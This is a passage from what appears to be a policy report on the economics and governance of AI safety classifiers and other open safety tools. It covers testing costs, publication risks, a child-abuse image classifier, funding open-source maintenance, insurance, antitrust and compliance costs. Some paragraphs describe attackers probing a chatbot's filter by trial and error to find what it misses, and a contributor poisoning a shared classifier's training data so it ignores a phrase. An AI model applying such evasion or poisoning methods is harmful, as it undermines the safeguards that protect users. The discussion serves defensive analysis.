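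Testing a classifier on 1,000 of the pharmacy's past questions would avoid some of these problems and measure false alarms fairly well. The catch rate is much harder to measure. To estimate a rate of about 80% to within five points, the pharmacy would need about 250 harmful examples. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, it would have to label about 250,000 messages to find them. It would probably have to ask its pharmacists to write examples instead, and these might not resemble what customers say.

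A trustworthy comparison would need recent, private test messages, commercial services set up to enforce the same policy as the open models, and testers who sell neither kind of classifier. None of these four tests meets all those conditions. The filters that AI companies build into their own products are even harder to compare, because outsiders usually can't test them separately from the model they protect. The evidence supports using a good open classifier for ordinary screening, but it doesn't establish that open classifiers are as good as the best closed ones.

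### What it costs to run an open classifier

Iris runs on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and needs about 9.8 trillion arithmetic operations per item. An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion a second. Even at a fifth of that speed, it could classify about 20 items a second, or more than 50 million a month. Most deployers would therefore be paying for a processor that is idle most of the time.

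Let *F* be the deployer's fixed monthly cost, *c* its computing cost per conversation and *p* the price that a paid service charges per conversation. Running the open model is cheaper when the monthly volume is above

*V* = *F*/(*p* − *c*)

Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour, or about $1,500 a month, a smaller machine costs $300 a month, and running either one takes $1,000 a month of an engineer's time. A deployer that only reviews past conversations can instead rent the H100 for a few hours at a time, for about $28 per million conversations. These prices are illustrative, and each conversation counts as one item.

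| How the deployer runs the model | Break-even if the paid service charges $0.10 per 1,000 | At $0.50 per 1,000 | At $1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, always on | 25 million a month | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| Smaller machine for a model like LeanGuard, always on | 13 million | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| H100, rented by the hour for past conversations | 14 million | 2.1 million | 1 million |

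With 10,000 conversations a month, the pharmacy would pay the middle-priced service $5, so running its own classifier makes no financial sense. A more efficient model wouldn't help much, since the engineer alone costs $1,000. Several small deployers could share one installation.

Reviewing the flags can cost far more than producing them. If reviewers earn $20 an hour and spend a minute on each flagged conversation, reviewing the 49,950 false alarms in a million conversations will take 833 hours and cost $16,650. Lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point would save $3,330, more than the monthly cost of the H100 and the engineer together. A deployer can avoid much of this expense by reviewing only the highest-scoring conversations, or by responding automatically, for example with a helpline number.

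An open model can't be cheaper than a free moderation service, for which *p* is zero. But if the deployer's own model has a false-positive rate one percentage point lower at the same catch rate, the saving on reviewers will cover the $2,500 for the H100 and the engineer at about 750,000 conversations a month. A deployer may also need its own model to keep medical details on its own machines, apply its own rules or process more conversations than the free service allows. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's free service can't classify audio, so the pharmacy would have to transcribe a recorded phone call first.

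### Whether publication helps attackers

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers often apply this principle more widely. They argue that if a defence fails once people understand it, it was already weak, and that publishing it lets honest people find the weakness first. If the deployer of an open classifier keeps its rules and threshold private, they work somewhat like a key.

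But an attacker can learn almost nothing about a cipher's key from its design, while a classifier's weights reveal a good deal about which messages it will miss, even if its threshold is secret. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can study them unnoticed for months.

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed deciding between these arguments by comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A hidden defence works best when it surprises the first attacker, attackers get few attempts and learn little from them, they don't share what they learn, and defenders can change the defence before the next attack. For example, a covered pit protects a path until somebody falls in and warns others. Disclosure improves security when attackers would soon learn the secret anyway and defenders can use the information to make repairs.

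By these conditions, secrecy only modestly protects a classifier on a public chatbot. Anyone can send the chatbot many messages, see which ones it refuses and share the results. A closed service's limits on requests slow this down but don't stop it. In 2025, Kang and colleagues found that the filters they tested, both open and closed, were generally vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

Publication helps defenders only if they act on what they learn. A supplier can retrain a faulty model and release a new version, but a deployer with no engineer may keep using the old one while attackers read about its faults. Open classifiers are therefore riskier for deployers that don't update them, though still safer than having no classifier, as many of those deployers otherwise would.

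Hu acknowledges that published test results could help an attacker find a model that often misses a particular kind of harm. But deployers need the same results to choose a model and decide which messages people should check. The case for publishing error rates is strong for ordinary content classifiers, because a determined attacker could discover many of their gaps by trial and error.

### A free classifier for approved organisations

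The comparison between open and closed classifiers is different for images of child sexual abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a new image shows such abuse, including images made by AI. PhotoDNA can't, because it only recognises known images. The classifier is free to organisations that OpenAI approves. OpenAI keeps the weights private but published a model card, a document that describes how a model works, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly.

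OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of which showed abuse, the new one would find about the same 200 by flagging about 520, leaving human reviewers about 480 fewer to check. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different services, so they can't be combined into a single accuracy rate.

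The model card also reveals a serious weakness. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images labeled "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A platform that knows this can send more images to human reviewers. François and Shen, who co-wrote the article, work at ROOST, which helped launch the classifier, but they use the published figures to demand improvement as well as to praise OpenAI. They add that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better, because their makers don't publish such figures.

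Limited competition explains some of this secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* notes that makers of general AI models began publishing performance figures partly because hundreds of models compete for developers, who want to compare them. But only a few suppliers offer classifiers for new abuse images, and the first to publish its errors risks criticism that the others avoid.

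The law makes outside tests even harder. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that testing AI models with child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material. An independent researcher can't simply collect images and repeat the evaluation.

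Under Swire's conditions, there is a much stronger case for keeping these weights private than for keeping the weights of a chatbot-message classifier private. Offenders could download them and privately study what the classifier misses. Few defenders could fix those gaps, because hardly any may lawfully hold the images they would need. Requiring approval also lets OpenAI check that someone will act on the flags. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This protects children and also keeps users from losing their accounts or facing accusations because of an unchecked mistake.

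The same conditions exclude people with good reasons to want the classifier. A two-person start-up may have nobody who can safely review abuse images. ROOST notes that its free program Coop provides the review and reporting software, but the start-up would still need to find and support the reviewers. A university team that wants to investigate the racial gap may have no platform and no flagged images to report, so it wouldn't meet conditions written for platforms. A company that can't send its users' private images to OpenAI can't use the classifier, even with OpenAI's approval.

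Organisations that OpenAI turns away have some alternatives. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends classifiers from Google and from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, whose classifier OpenAI itself was using in 2025. It also warns that OpenAI's general moderation service is no substitute, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. According to ROOST, classifiers for new abuse images have often been prohibitively expensive and hard to obtain, and the free ones have similar approval conditions. A second free supplier still helps, because an applicant that one company rejects can try the other.

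OpenAI could keep the weights private and still allow better scrutiny. In its model card, it calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate these classifiers are. An organisation with legal authority to hold the images could run every supplier's classifier on the same set and publish the error rates for each age and racial group. Platforms could then compare OpenAI's classifier with Google's and Thorn's without anyone releasing the images or the weights.

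## Who pays to maintain free tools

A free classifier that performs as well as its paid rivals in 2026 will fall behind them by 2028 unless somebody keeps working on it. It needs repairs for as long as people use it, and a free licence brings in no money to pay for them.

### Why released tools decay

A safety classifier needs maintenance because people who want harmful answers invent new phrasings, deployers add languages, and providers replace the models whose answers it judges. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages with familiar phrasing and 50% of those with unfamiliar phrasing. If all harmful messages start out familiar and 3% of the remaining familiar ones are replaced by unfamiliar ones each month, the catch rate will fall to about 78% after a year and 69% after two. To restore it, the supplier has to collect new examples, pay people to label them, then retrain and test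 the classifier.

Monitoring software also decays, because the systems it reads data from change. If the chatbot's supplier renames the field that holds the account number, a rule that counts each customer's questions may silently stop working. Both the software and the outside code it relies on also have security flaws that need fixing. Audit log software needs the same repairs but no new examples, so it's usually the cheapest of the three to maintain.

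ROOST used donors' money and free legal help to buy the commercial product that became Coop. But "acquiring the code was the easy part", according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). The product had existed only as a hosted service, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it themselves. More than 50 people have since contributed code, documentation, bug reports and reviews.

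Users see little of the cost of maintaining free tools. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes Kyodo, a small messaging platform that runs Coop for $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives would have cost. The $260 covers only servers and similar infrastructure. It doesn't pay for the help Kyodo's engineers got from ROOST's community when incomplete instructions held them up. The community helped them find errors and save storage, and somebody fixed one problem within two days.

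### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts internet traffic. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in it that exposed websites' secret keys. A computer can check that an encrypted connection still works by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one word, claim that it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory.

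*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites. OpenSSL was also the default encryption software on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices in 2014, the year the flaw was disclosed. Yet the project had nearly 1,500 unresolved issues, no policy for handling security flaws and no release plan.

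Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in an essay that Zeus News linked to. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, enough for eight hours of work at the team's consulting rate of $250 an hour. The team lived on consulting and other jobs, and only Stephen Henson had no other employment. Customers had signed contracts worth about $100,000 that nobody had time to carry out. With few exceptions, these contracts paid for particular features, not for reviewing code or improving security.

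After Heartbleed, about 200 people donated a total of around $9,000 to OpenSSL in a week, mostly in amounts of $5 or $10. Marquess thought that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers, and that the companies and governments that used it should pay for them.

Marquess gives reasons to doubt that lack of money caused the flaw. An experienced developer wrote the faulty code, the team reviewed it, and large companies with far more resources used it for two years before anyone reported the problem. More staff would have made it more likely, but not certain, that the team found the flaw earlier.

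### What the rescue money bought

Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. It asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years and gave each contributor a seat on the steering committee, according to eWeek. By 2015 it had commitments of about $5.5 million (eWeek, 2015), or roughly $1.8 million a year for all the projects it might support. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the first grants would go to OpenSSL and two other widely used programs. OpenSSL would get two full-time developers, and a separate group would get money to audit OpenSSL's code.

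Other donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2014 OpenSSL had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them full-time. Walden found large improvements:

| | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | About 46 | About 169 |
| People who had contributed code | 51 in 16 years | 554 in under six years |
| Automated tests of small parts of the code | 42 | 152 |
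| Security flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 in 2017–2019 |

The number of reported flaws rose because people had started looking for them. Of the 91 reported between 2014 and 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a low count may simply mean nobody is looking, so a deployer should be wary of an open safety tool with no reported flaws and little recent activity.

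The study covers only one project, which received money and worldwide attention at the same time, so Walden can't separate their effects. More than half of the new contributors made only a single change. But the paid developers could do the long, dull jobs that occasional volunteers rarely take on, such as cleaning up the whole codebase in 2015.

The initiative paid its two developers for three years. OpenSSL (2023) explains that later sponsorship was neither large nor stable enough to hire people, so the project came to rely on support contracts. Some customers pay for help with old versions that the project has otherwise stopped updating, and others need a certificate that their products meet US government encryption standards. By 2023 about 70 contracts paid for eight full-time staff. OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the project's commercial arm, reported 21 staff at the end of 2025, with all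 its revenue from support contracts and 86% of customers renewing. A separate nonprofit, OpenSSL Foundation (2024), still takes donations from companies such as Bloomberg and Microsoft.

The best-known rescue of a free security tool, OpenSSL, led to a business that sells support and certificates while everyone gets the same encryption for free. A free safety tool could be funded in a similar way if large deployers wanted guaranteed support or proof of compliance, though OpenSSL had users for more than 15 years before it managed this.

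### The volunteer who planted a backdoor

Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful improvements. Other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He did, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of many affected machines.

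Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He investigated, found the backdoor and announced it on 29 March 2024, before it had reached the standard versions of the main Linux systems.

Money might have helped Collin, the XZ maintainer whose exhaustion gave the attacker an opening. But a funder looking for the project's most active developer in 2023 could easily have paid the attacker, Jia Tan. Walden suggests that activity is a better sign of security than the number of known flaws, yet XZ looked active because Jia Tan was working on it.

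Since 2017, OpenSSL has required two approved developers to check each change. XZ couldn't have relied on such a rule because it had only two maintainers, and one of them, Jia Tan, was the attacker. Jia Tan also put part of the backdoor only in the packaged release, not in the public code that outsiders were likely to read. Independent people could have caught this by rebuilding the package from the public code and comparing the result with the release. Shared classifiers need similar checks on their training data, because a volunteer could contribute thousands of good examples along with a few hundred that teach the classifier to ignore a particular phrase.

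### Why great value brings in little money

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, 2024) estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion. It put the total at $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses. A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users therefore adds $1 million to the lower figure and $2 billion to the higher one. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) notes that the higher figure ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending on the assumptions.

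Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that companies wouldn't each rewrite everything, because some firm would write a replacement and sell it to the rest. An appendix to the study estimates the value in that case at only $177 million, about 50,000 times less than the main estimate. That figure is also hard to accept, since it is far below the cost of writing the software once. The estimates show that sharing avoids an enormous amount of duplicated work, but they don't measure what users would pay.

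Even a reliable figure in the trillions wouldn't produce funding. It measures what users would lose if all the software vanished, but a company deciding whether to donate considers what it would lose by keeping its $10,000. That is usually almost nothing, because the company can still use whatever others pay for. Company budgets are another obstacle. Marquess recommended support contracts partly because accounts departments know how to pay for a contract but are baffled by a request to give money away.

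The work also depends on few people. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, about 5% of developers account for more than 90% of the value in the study. If one of them burns out, as Collin nearly did, thousands of companies can be affected without knowing the person's name.

Companies have some selfish reasons to contribute to open-source projects. In a Linux Foundation survey that Wladawsky-Berger describes, organisations kept an average of 86 privately modified copies of open-source components. Updating each copy for a new release took about 60 hours, or 5,160 hours for all 86. A company can avoid this work by persuading the project to adopt its changes. Respondents estimated that contributing brought benefits worth 2.5 times its cost. This figure is probably too high, because they were judging their own decisions and the foundation that ran the survey depends on contributions. It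 also covers changes that contributors wanted for themselves, whereas paying someone else to answer a project's security reports would not save a company this updating work.

### Who pays and who decides

| Source of money | Who controls the work | If the payer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from companies and foundations | The nonprofit, with donors sometimes on its board or committees | The nonprofit cuts staff unless it finds other donors |
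| Paid features and support | The seller, guided by its paying customers | One lost customer matters little, but a sale of the company can end the service |
| Government funds | Officials, who choose projects and tasks | A budget cut can end many grants at once |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, within rules set by law | Companies can't leave while they remain in the business |

ROOST depends mainly on gifts. François's *Launching ROOST* put its initial funding at $28 million, while ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) reported more than $27 million for the first four years. Donors include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and the Knight and McGovern foundations. If ROOST spread $27 million evenly over four years, it would have $6.75 million a year. That would pay for 27 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, but leave nothing for servers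 or for buying other companies' code. ROOST would need new money by early 2029.

François stresses that ROOST is a nonprofit and "not a corporate membership organization". But at launch Discord's chief legal officer chaired its board, and Roblox was to help lead its technical advisory committee. People who run large platforms know what such software needs, and there's no evidence that they have misused these positions. They may still favour tools that suit their own companies, such as Osprey, over tools that a small pharmacy could run more easily. François (2025) says in *ROOST in Review* that ROOST has also revived abandoned projects, which is work that donors' own companies have the least reason to do.

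Discord supported the idea partly because it had once lost a paid supplier. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, which screened content for other companies, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025). Discord had to build its own system. If ROOST ran out of money, Coop's users would keep their copies, though these would slowly become outdated.

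Governments can pay for work that no customer orders. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, pays developers to maintain and secure widely used open-source software. The PHP Foundation reports that the agency paid for a security audit of PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the organization's support for a similar European fund. The German agency usually funds general building blocks such as programming languages and encryption software. An open program for audit logs would fit well. Funding a classifier would be more awkward, because a government that pays to update it could influence what it classifies as harmful.

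Public money doesn't always go to upkeep. US defence agencies supported OpenSSL for over a decade, but their money went to certifying it for government use, which Marquess wrote did nothing to improve its overall quality. Public funding can also be unreliable. In April 2025, the US contract behind CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it.

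### Whether public money displaces private money

Suppose a bank will spend $3 million a year to maintain a shared monitoring tool. If the state contributes $2 million, the bank can cut its own payment to $1 million, and the tool will be no better. Economists call this crowding out. The state would have to pay more than $3 million a year to improve the tool.

Real donors don't respond so exactly, since many also value being seen to give. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied US charities and estimated in 2011 that a government grant of $1,000 reduced private donations by about $750. Almost all of the fall occurred because the charities did less fundraising once they had the grant. This suggests that a government could limit the loss by requiring a project to keep seeking other money, or by matching what it raises.

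Those were charities with many donors, and it's unclear how well the result applies to software. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received only about $2,000 a year in gifts, so public money could have displaced little giving. It might have displaced consulting income too, but that would have been welcome if it freed the developers to work on security. The danger is greater for tools that companies already support out of self-interest. If a government took over the upkeep of Osprey, Discord could withdraw its engineers and still use the tool. Public funds are therefore best spent on tools, or parts of tools, that no company would pay to maintain, such as test data in smaller languages.

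### Making AI companies insure each other

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could make the developers of the most advanced AI models pay for shared safety research. Developers spend too little on it now because they have to pay up front and rivals share the benefits. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company didn't fund the paper.

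As with the shared classifier, five developers may all refuse to pay for a $10 million project that would gain each of them $4 million. But if the project is research that makes catastrophes less costly, an insurer covering all five would expect to pay out $20 million less, so it would fund the project and want every customer to use the results. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would save more than $4 million, and the project would again go unfunded.

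For this reason, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would require developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would also forbid them to meet this requirement through a "captive", an insurer that a developer owns and that covers only that developer, because a captive would leave each developer with the same weak incentive.

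Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout says insurance is beneficial overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and research prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Critics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information. A single insurer doesn't need low prices to win customers, but without competitors it may also become slow or expensive. Trout considers other objections, including that risks with no history are hard to price and that lawmakers may treat insurance as a substitute for safety rules.

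The insurer would count only the losses it has to cover. If victims can't sue, or their losses exceed the policy's limit, the insurer will still find research that protects them too expensive. The scheme is also a poor fit for everyday tools. A mutual of five developers might pay for research on better classifiers, but it would gain little by fixing Coop for a messaging platform or answering the pharmacy's questions. Compulsory insurance for deployers would suit everyday tools better, but with thousands of deployers and many competing insurers, it would bring back the free-rider problem.

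### When the owner changes the licence

A company that owns an open-source tool can release the next version on stricter terms. HashiCorp did this in August 2023 with Terraform, a program that many companies use to set up their cloud systems. HashiCorp had accepted outside contributions under agreements that let it change the licence. The new terms still let most customers use Terraform for free, but barred companies from using it in products that competed with HashiCorp's own. HashiCorp said that other firms were profiting from its work without giving enough back.

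Older versions stayed under the old licence, so a group of those firms copied the last open version and developed it separately, which programmers call a fork. Four of the firms pledged to pay for 18 full-time engineers for at least five years. The Linux Foundation took in the project, now called OpenTofu, in September 2023, and the first stable version appeared in January 2024. Forks can also put pressure on the original owner. The company behind Redis, a popular database, adopted a restrictive licence in March 2024. A well-funded fork appeared within days, and the company offered an open-source licence again in May 2025.

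Rich companies whose businesses depended on the software backed both forks. A safety tool may have thousands of users like the pharmacy but none that can spare 18 engineers. A classifier is also harder to fork if its maker published the weights but not the training data. If OpenAI put its next safety classifier under a stricter licence, deployers could still use and retrain gpt-oss-safeguard, but they would have to collect their own training examples. Forking Osprey or a program for audit logs would be easier, because the published code contains most of what a new team needs.

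Users can reduce the risk by checking who owns a tool before they come to depend on it. If many contributors have kept their own copyrights, no single company can change the terms for everybody. A nonprofit owner can run out of money, but it has less to gain than a company from shutting out competitors.

### Cooperation and antitrust law

Paying for shared tools often requires rivals to work together, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust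 law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work needn't wait for an exemption.

Sharing a safety tool raises much less antitrust concern than agreeing to slow down. Such an agreement would limit what rivals offer their customers, which is close to the kind of deal antitrust law treats most severely. Companies that jointly maintain a classifier lower each other's costs and can still compete on price, speed, quality and safety. If the tool is open source, they also can't use it to shut out a newcomer.

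AI companies that share a safety filter could break competition law if they also agreed on how much harm it should catch, promised not to add stronger protection of their own, or told each other when they planned to release new models. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but they broke the law by agreeing not to clean the exhaust better than the legal standard required, although they knew how to. AI companies can avoid most of this risk by developing the filter in public, letting anyone take part and leaving each deployer to set its own thresholds.

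## What legal requirements do to safety and competition

The AI Act's logging duties haven't started, and its ban on abusive images has only just taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how either affects safety. Older rules on computer security and privacy give some idea of how often organisations comply with such duties and who bears the burden.

### Most agencies missed the 2021 logging order

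In 2021 the White House budget office ordered US civilian agencies to keep better logs of activity on their computers and networks. The order, Memorandum M-21-31, followed the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks through a supplier's software. It graded agencies from level 0 to level 3 and gave them until August 2023 to reach level 3. They had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them immediately, and for 18 months in cheaper cold storage.

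The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that three had reached level 3 by the deadline, three were at level 1 and 17 were at level 0. An agency was graded level 0 if it met none or only some of the requirements for its most critical logs, so an agency at level 0 may still have kept logs.

The agencies said their main difficulties were a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing information about threats. National Academies slides on GAO's findings show that eight of the 23 agencies cited staffing as an obstacle to meeting the logging order in particular. One official would have needed a team three times as large to meet some of the order's requirements. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) explains that agencies also needed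 advanced software to make sense of so many logs.

The same agencies did better at installing software that monitors individual computers for attacks. All 23 had begun, and 16 reported covering at least 80% of their machines. An agency can buy that software and roll it out, whereas complete logging requires changes to hundreds of separate systems, some very old.

GAO's later updates don't give the number of agencies at each level, but in May 2026 all 19 of its recommendations to finish the logging work were still open because the agencies hadn't given GAO enough evidence that they had finished it. By then, many agencies had been getting Microsoft's expanded logs free for two years, so price can't have been the only obstacle.

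The State Department is one of the 19, yet its staff were the first to notice the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, using one log and a rule they had written. The order graded agencies mainly on how completely they collected and stored logs, so an agency's level is a poor guide to whether it can catch an intruder.

On 22 May 2026 the budget office cancelled the order and replaced it with a lighter one. Agencies must now keep their logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Under Vought's new grading, agencies will report what share of their systems has reached each level, so one neglected system no longer lowers the whole agency's grade. To reach the higher levels, a system's logs must also trigger useful alerts, and staff must regularly check and adjust the alert rules.

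CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) quotes Nick Leiserson, who worked on cybersecurity policy in the Biden White House, criticizing the timing of the change. The old order lapsed at once, but agencies had to wait at least 90 days for guidance on the new one. Leiserson fears that they will have little reason to budget for logging for six months or more.

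Companies may try harder to comply than the agencies did, because they can face heavy fines for breaking the AI Act, while GAO can't fine an agency that misses a deadline. But the threat of a fine doesn't give a company more trained staff, and a small deployer has far fewer than a government department.

### What compliance costs per customer

Some costs of compliance are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose two companies sell software for scoring job applications, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, and charge each customer €5,000 a year. Each has to set up a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. This costs €250,000, which the company spreads over five years, plus €70,000 a year to maintain. The yearly cost is

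250,000/5 + 70,000 = €120,000

| Customers | Yearly cost per customer | Share of the €5,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €2,400 | 48% |
| 500 | €240 | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | €24 | 0.5% |

The company with 50 customers can hardly survive this unless it raises its price, and then it loses customers to the company with 5,000. A cost that grows with use doesn't have this effect. If storing logs costs €10 per customer, both companies spend 0.2% of their price on it. A duty to keep logs therefore distorts competition less than a duty to maintain elaborate procedures. Sellers that charge by volume also help small firms comply, because a small charge per message replaces the fixed cost of running a classifier.

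The figures in the example are close to an estimate by CEPS, a Brussels research institute that studied the AI Act's costs for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) stresses that a company pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have such a system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff say that most makers of AI systems already have one, and that counting its cost would be "misleading". Medical device makers probably have one, since other laws already require it, but a start-up that sells hiring software is less likely to.

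Other estimates differ widely. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (European Commission, 2025), which accompanied the proposal for the 2026 amendment, gives much lower figures, and its discussion of compliance costs doesn't include Mills's range. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) gives an even higher figure, which it also attributes to the Commission.

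| Source | Estimated cost | Who would pay it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Up to about €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases | A company that already follows standard business procedures |
| Mills | €23,850–40,400 per system | Makers of "certain" high-risk systems |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A company that sets up a quality management system from nothing |
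| DIGITALEUROPE | Up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year | A small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system |

The Commission's staff admit that no reliable calculations exist, since most of the Act didn't yet apply when they wrote. Their lower figures come from a 2021 assessment, made before lawmakers settled the text. They also estimate that costs would be 34% higher without technical standards, based on a small survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early. The 34% is an average that appears to count the 40% of companies that gave no estimate as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out would raise it to about 57%.

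Finding out which rules apply is another fixed cost for companies. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews with companies, concludes that they struggle more with the overlap between EU laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, than with the AI Act alone. Small firms often can't tell which rules cover a particular use.

Large companies complain about the Act too. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act imposes significant costs on US technology firms, the leading suppliers of AI to the EU. A large firm can pay more in total than a small rival and still gain an advantage, because it pays less per customer.

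### Fewer web vendors after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, limits how companies use personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how it affected the outside vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France. Each time, they recorded which vendors the site contacted.

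| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all kinds | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Market concentration, all kinds | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites tended to drop small vendors and keep large ones, especially those that Google and Facebook owned. The websites may have thought that large vendors offered better products or were more likely to obey the law. Johnson and colleagues didn't observe prices, so they can't tell whether customers paid more.

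The rebound is hard to interpret because websites' use of vendors had been growing for years, and there was no clean comparison group, since every website with EU visitors had to obey the law. Weak enforcement may also have contributed. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Many websites contacted vendors before visitors had agreed. A legal duty can thus hurt small suppliers in its first week, when firms fear fines, and protect the public less as that fear fades.

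The GDPR discouraged websites from using vendors, whereas a legal duty to have safety tools would lead deployers to seek them out. The closest parallel is with vendors of privacy tools, such as programs that ask visitors for consent. Websites' use of these vendors more than doubled. A legal duty to screen messages would probably also increase sales of classifiers. Cautious deployers might still choose the best-known supplier, because a regulator is less likely to question that choice.

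### Free tools alongside a duty

ROOST describes a similar problem in child protection. A small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered services report too little or nothing. ROOST warns that stricter rules without better tools could create a market where "only incumbents can comply". It believes many smaller services want to report abuse but lack the tools to do so, and its free program Coop is meant to provide them.

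This argument has some force, although ROOST benefits if lawmakers accept it. Suppose a service would need $40,000 a year for software and $60,000 for reviewers to comply with a duty to find and report abuse. Free software would cut the cost of complying from $100,000 to $60,000. That would keep the service in business if it could afford $70,000, but with only $50,000 it would still have to close or break the law. A government that wants such services to survive would also have to help pay for reviewers, or let several services share them.

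Lawmakers can instead exempt small companies, but these may run the services with the weakest protections. A platform with two employees can host as much abuse per user as a large one. Exempting small firms only from paperwork, while still requiring them to report the abuse they find, does less harm than exempting them entirely.

### How companies can comply without reducing harm

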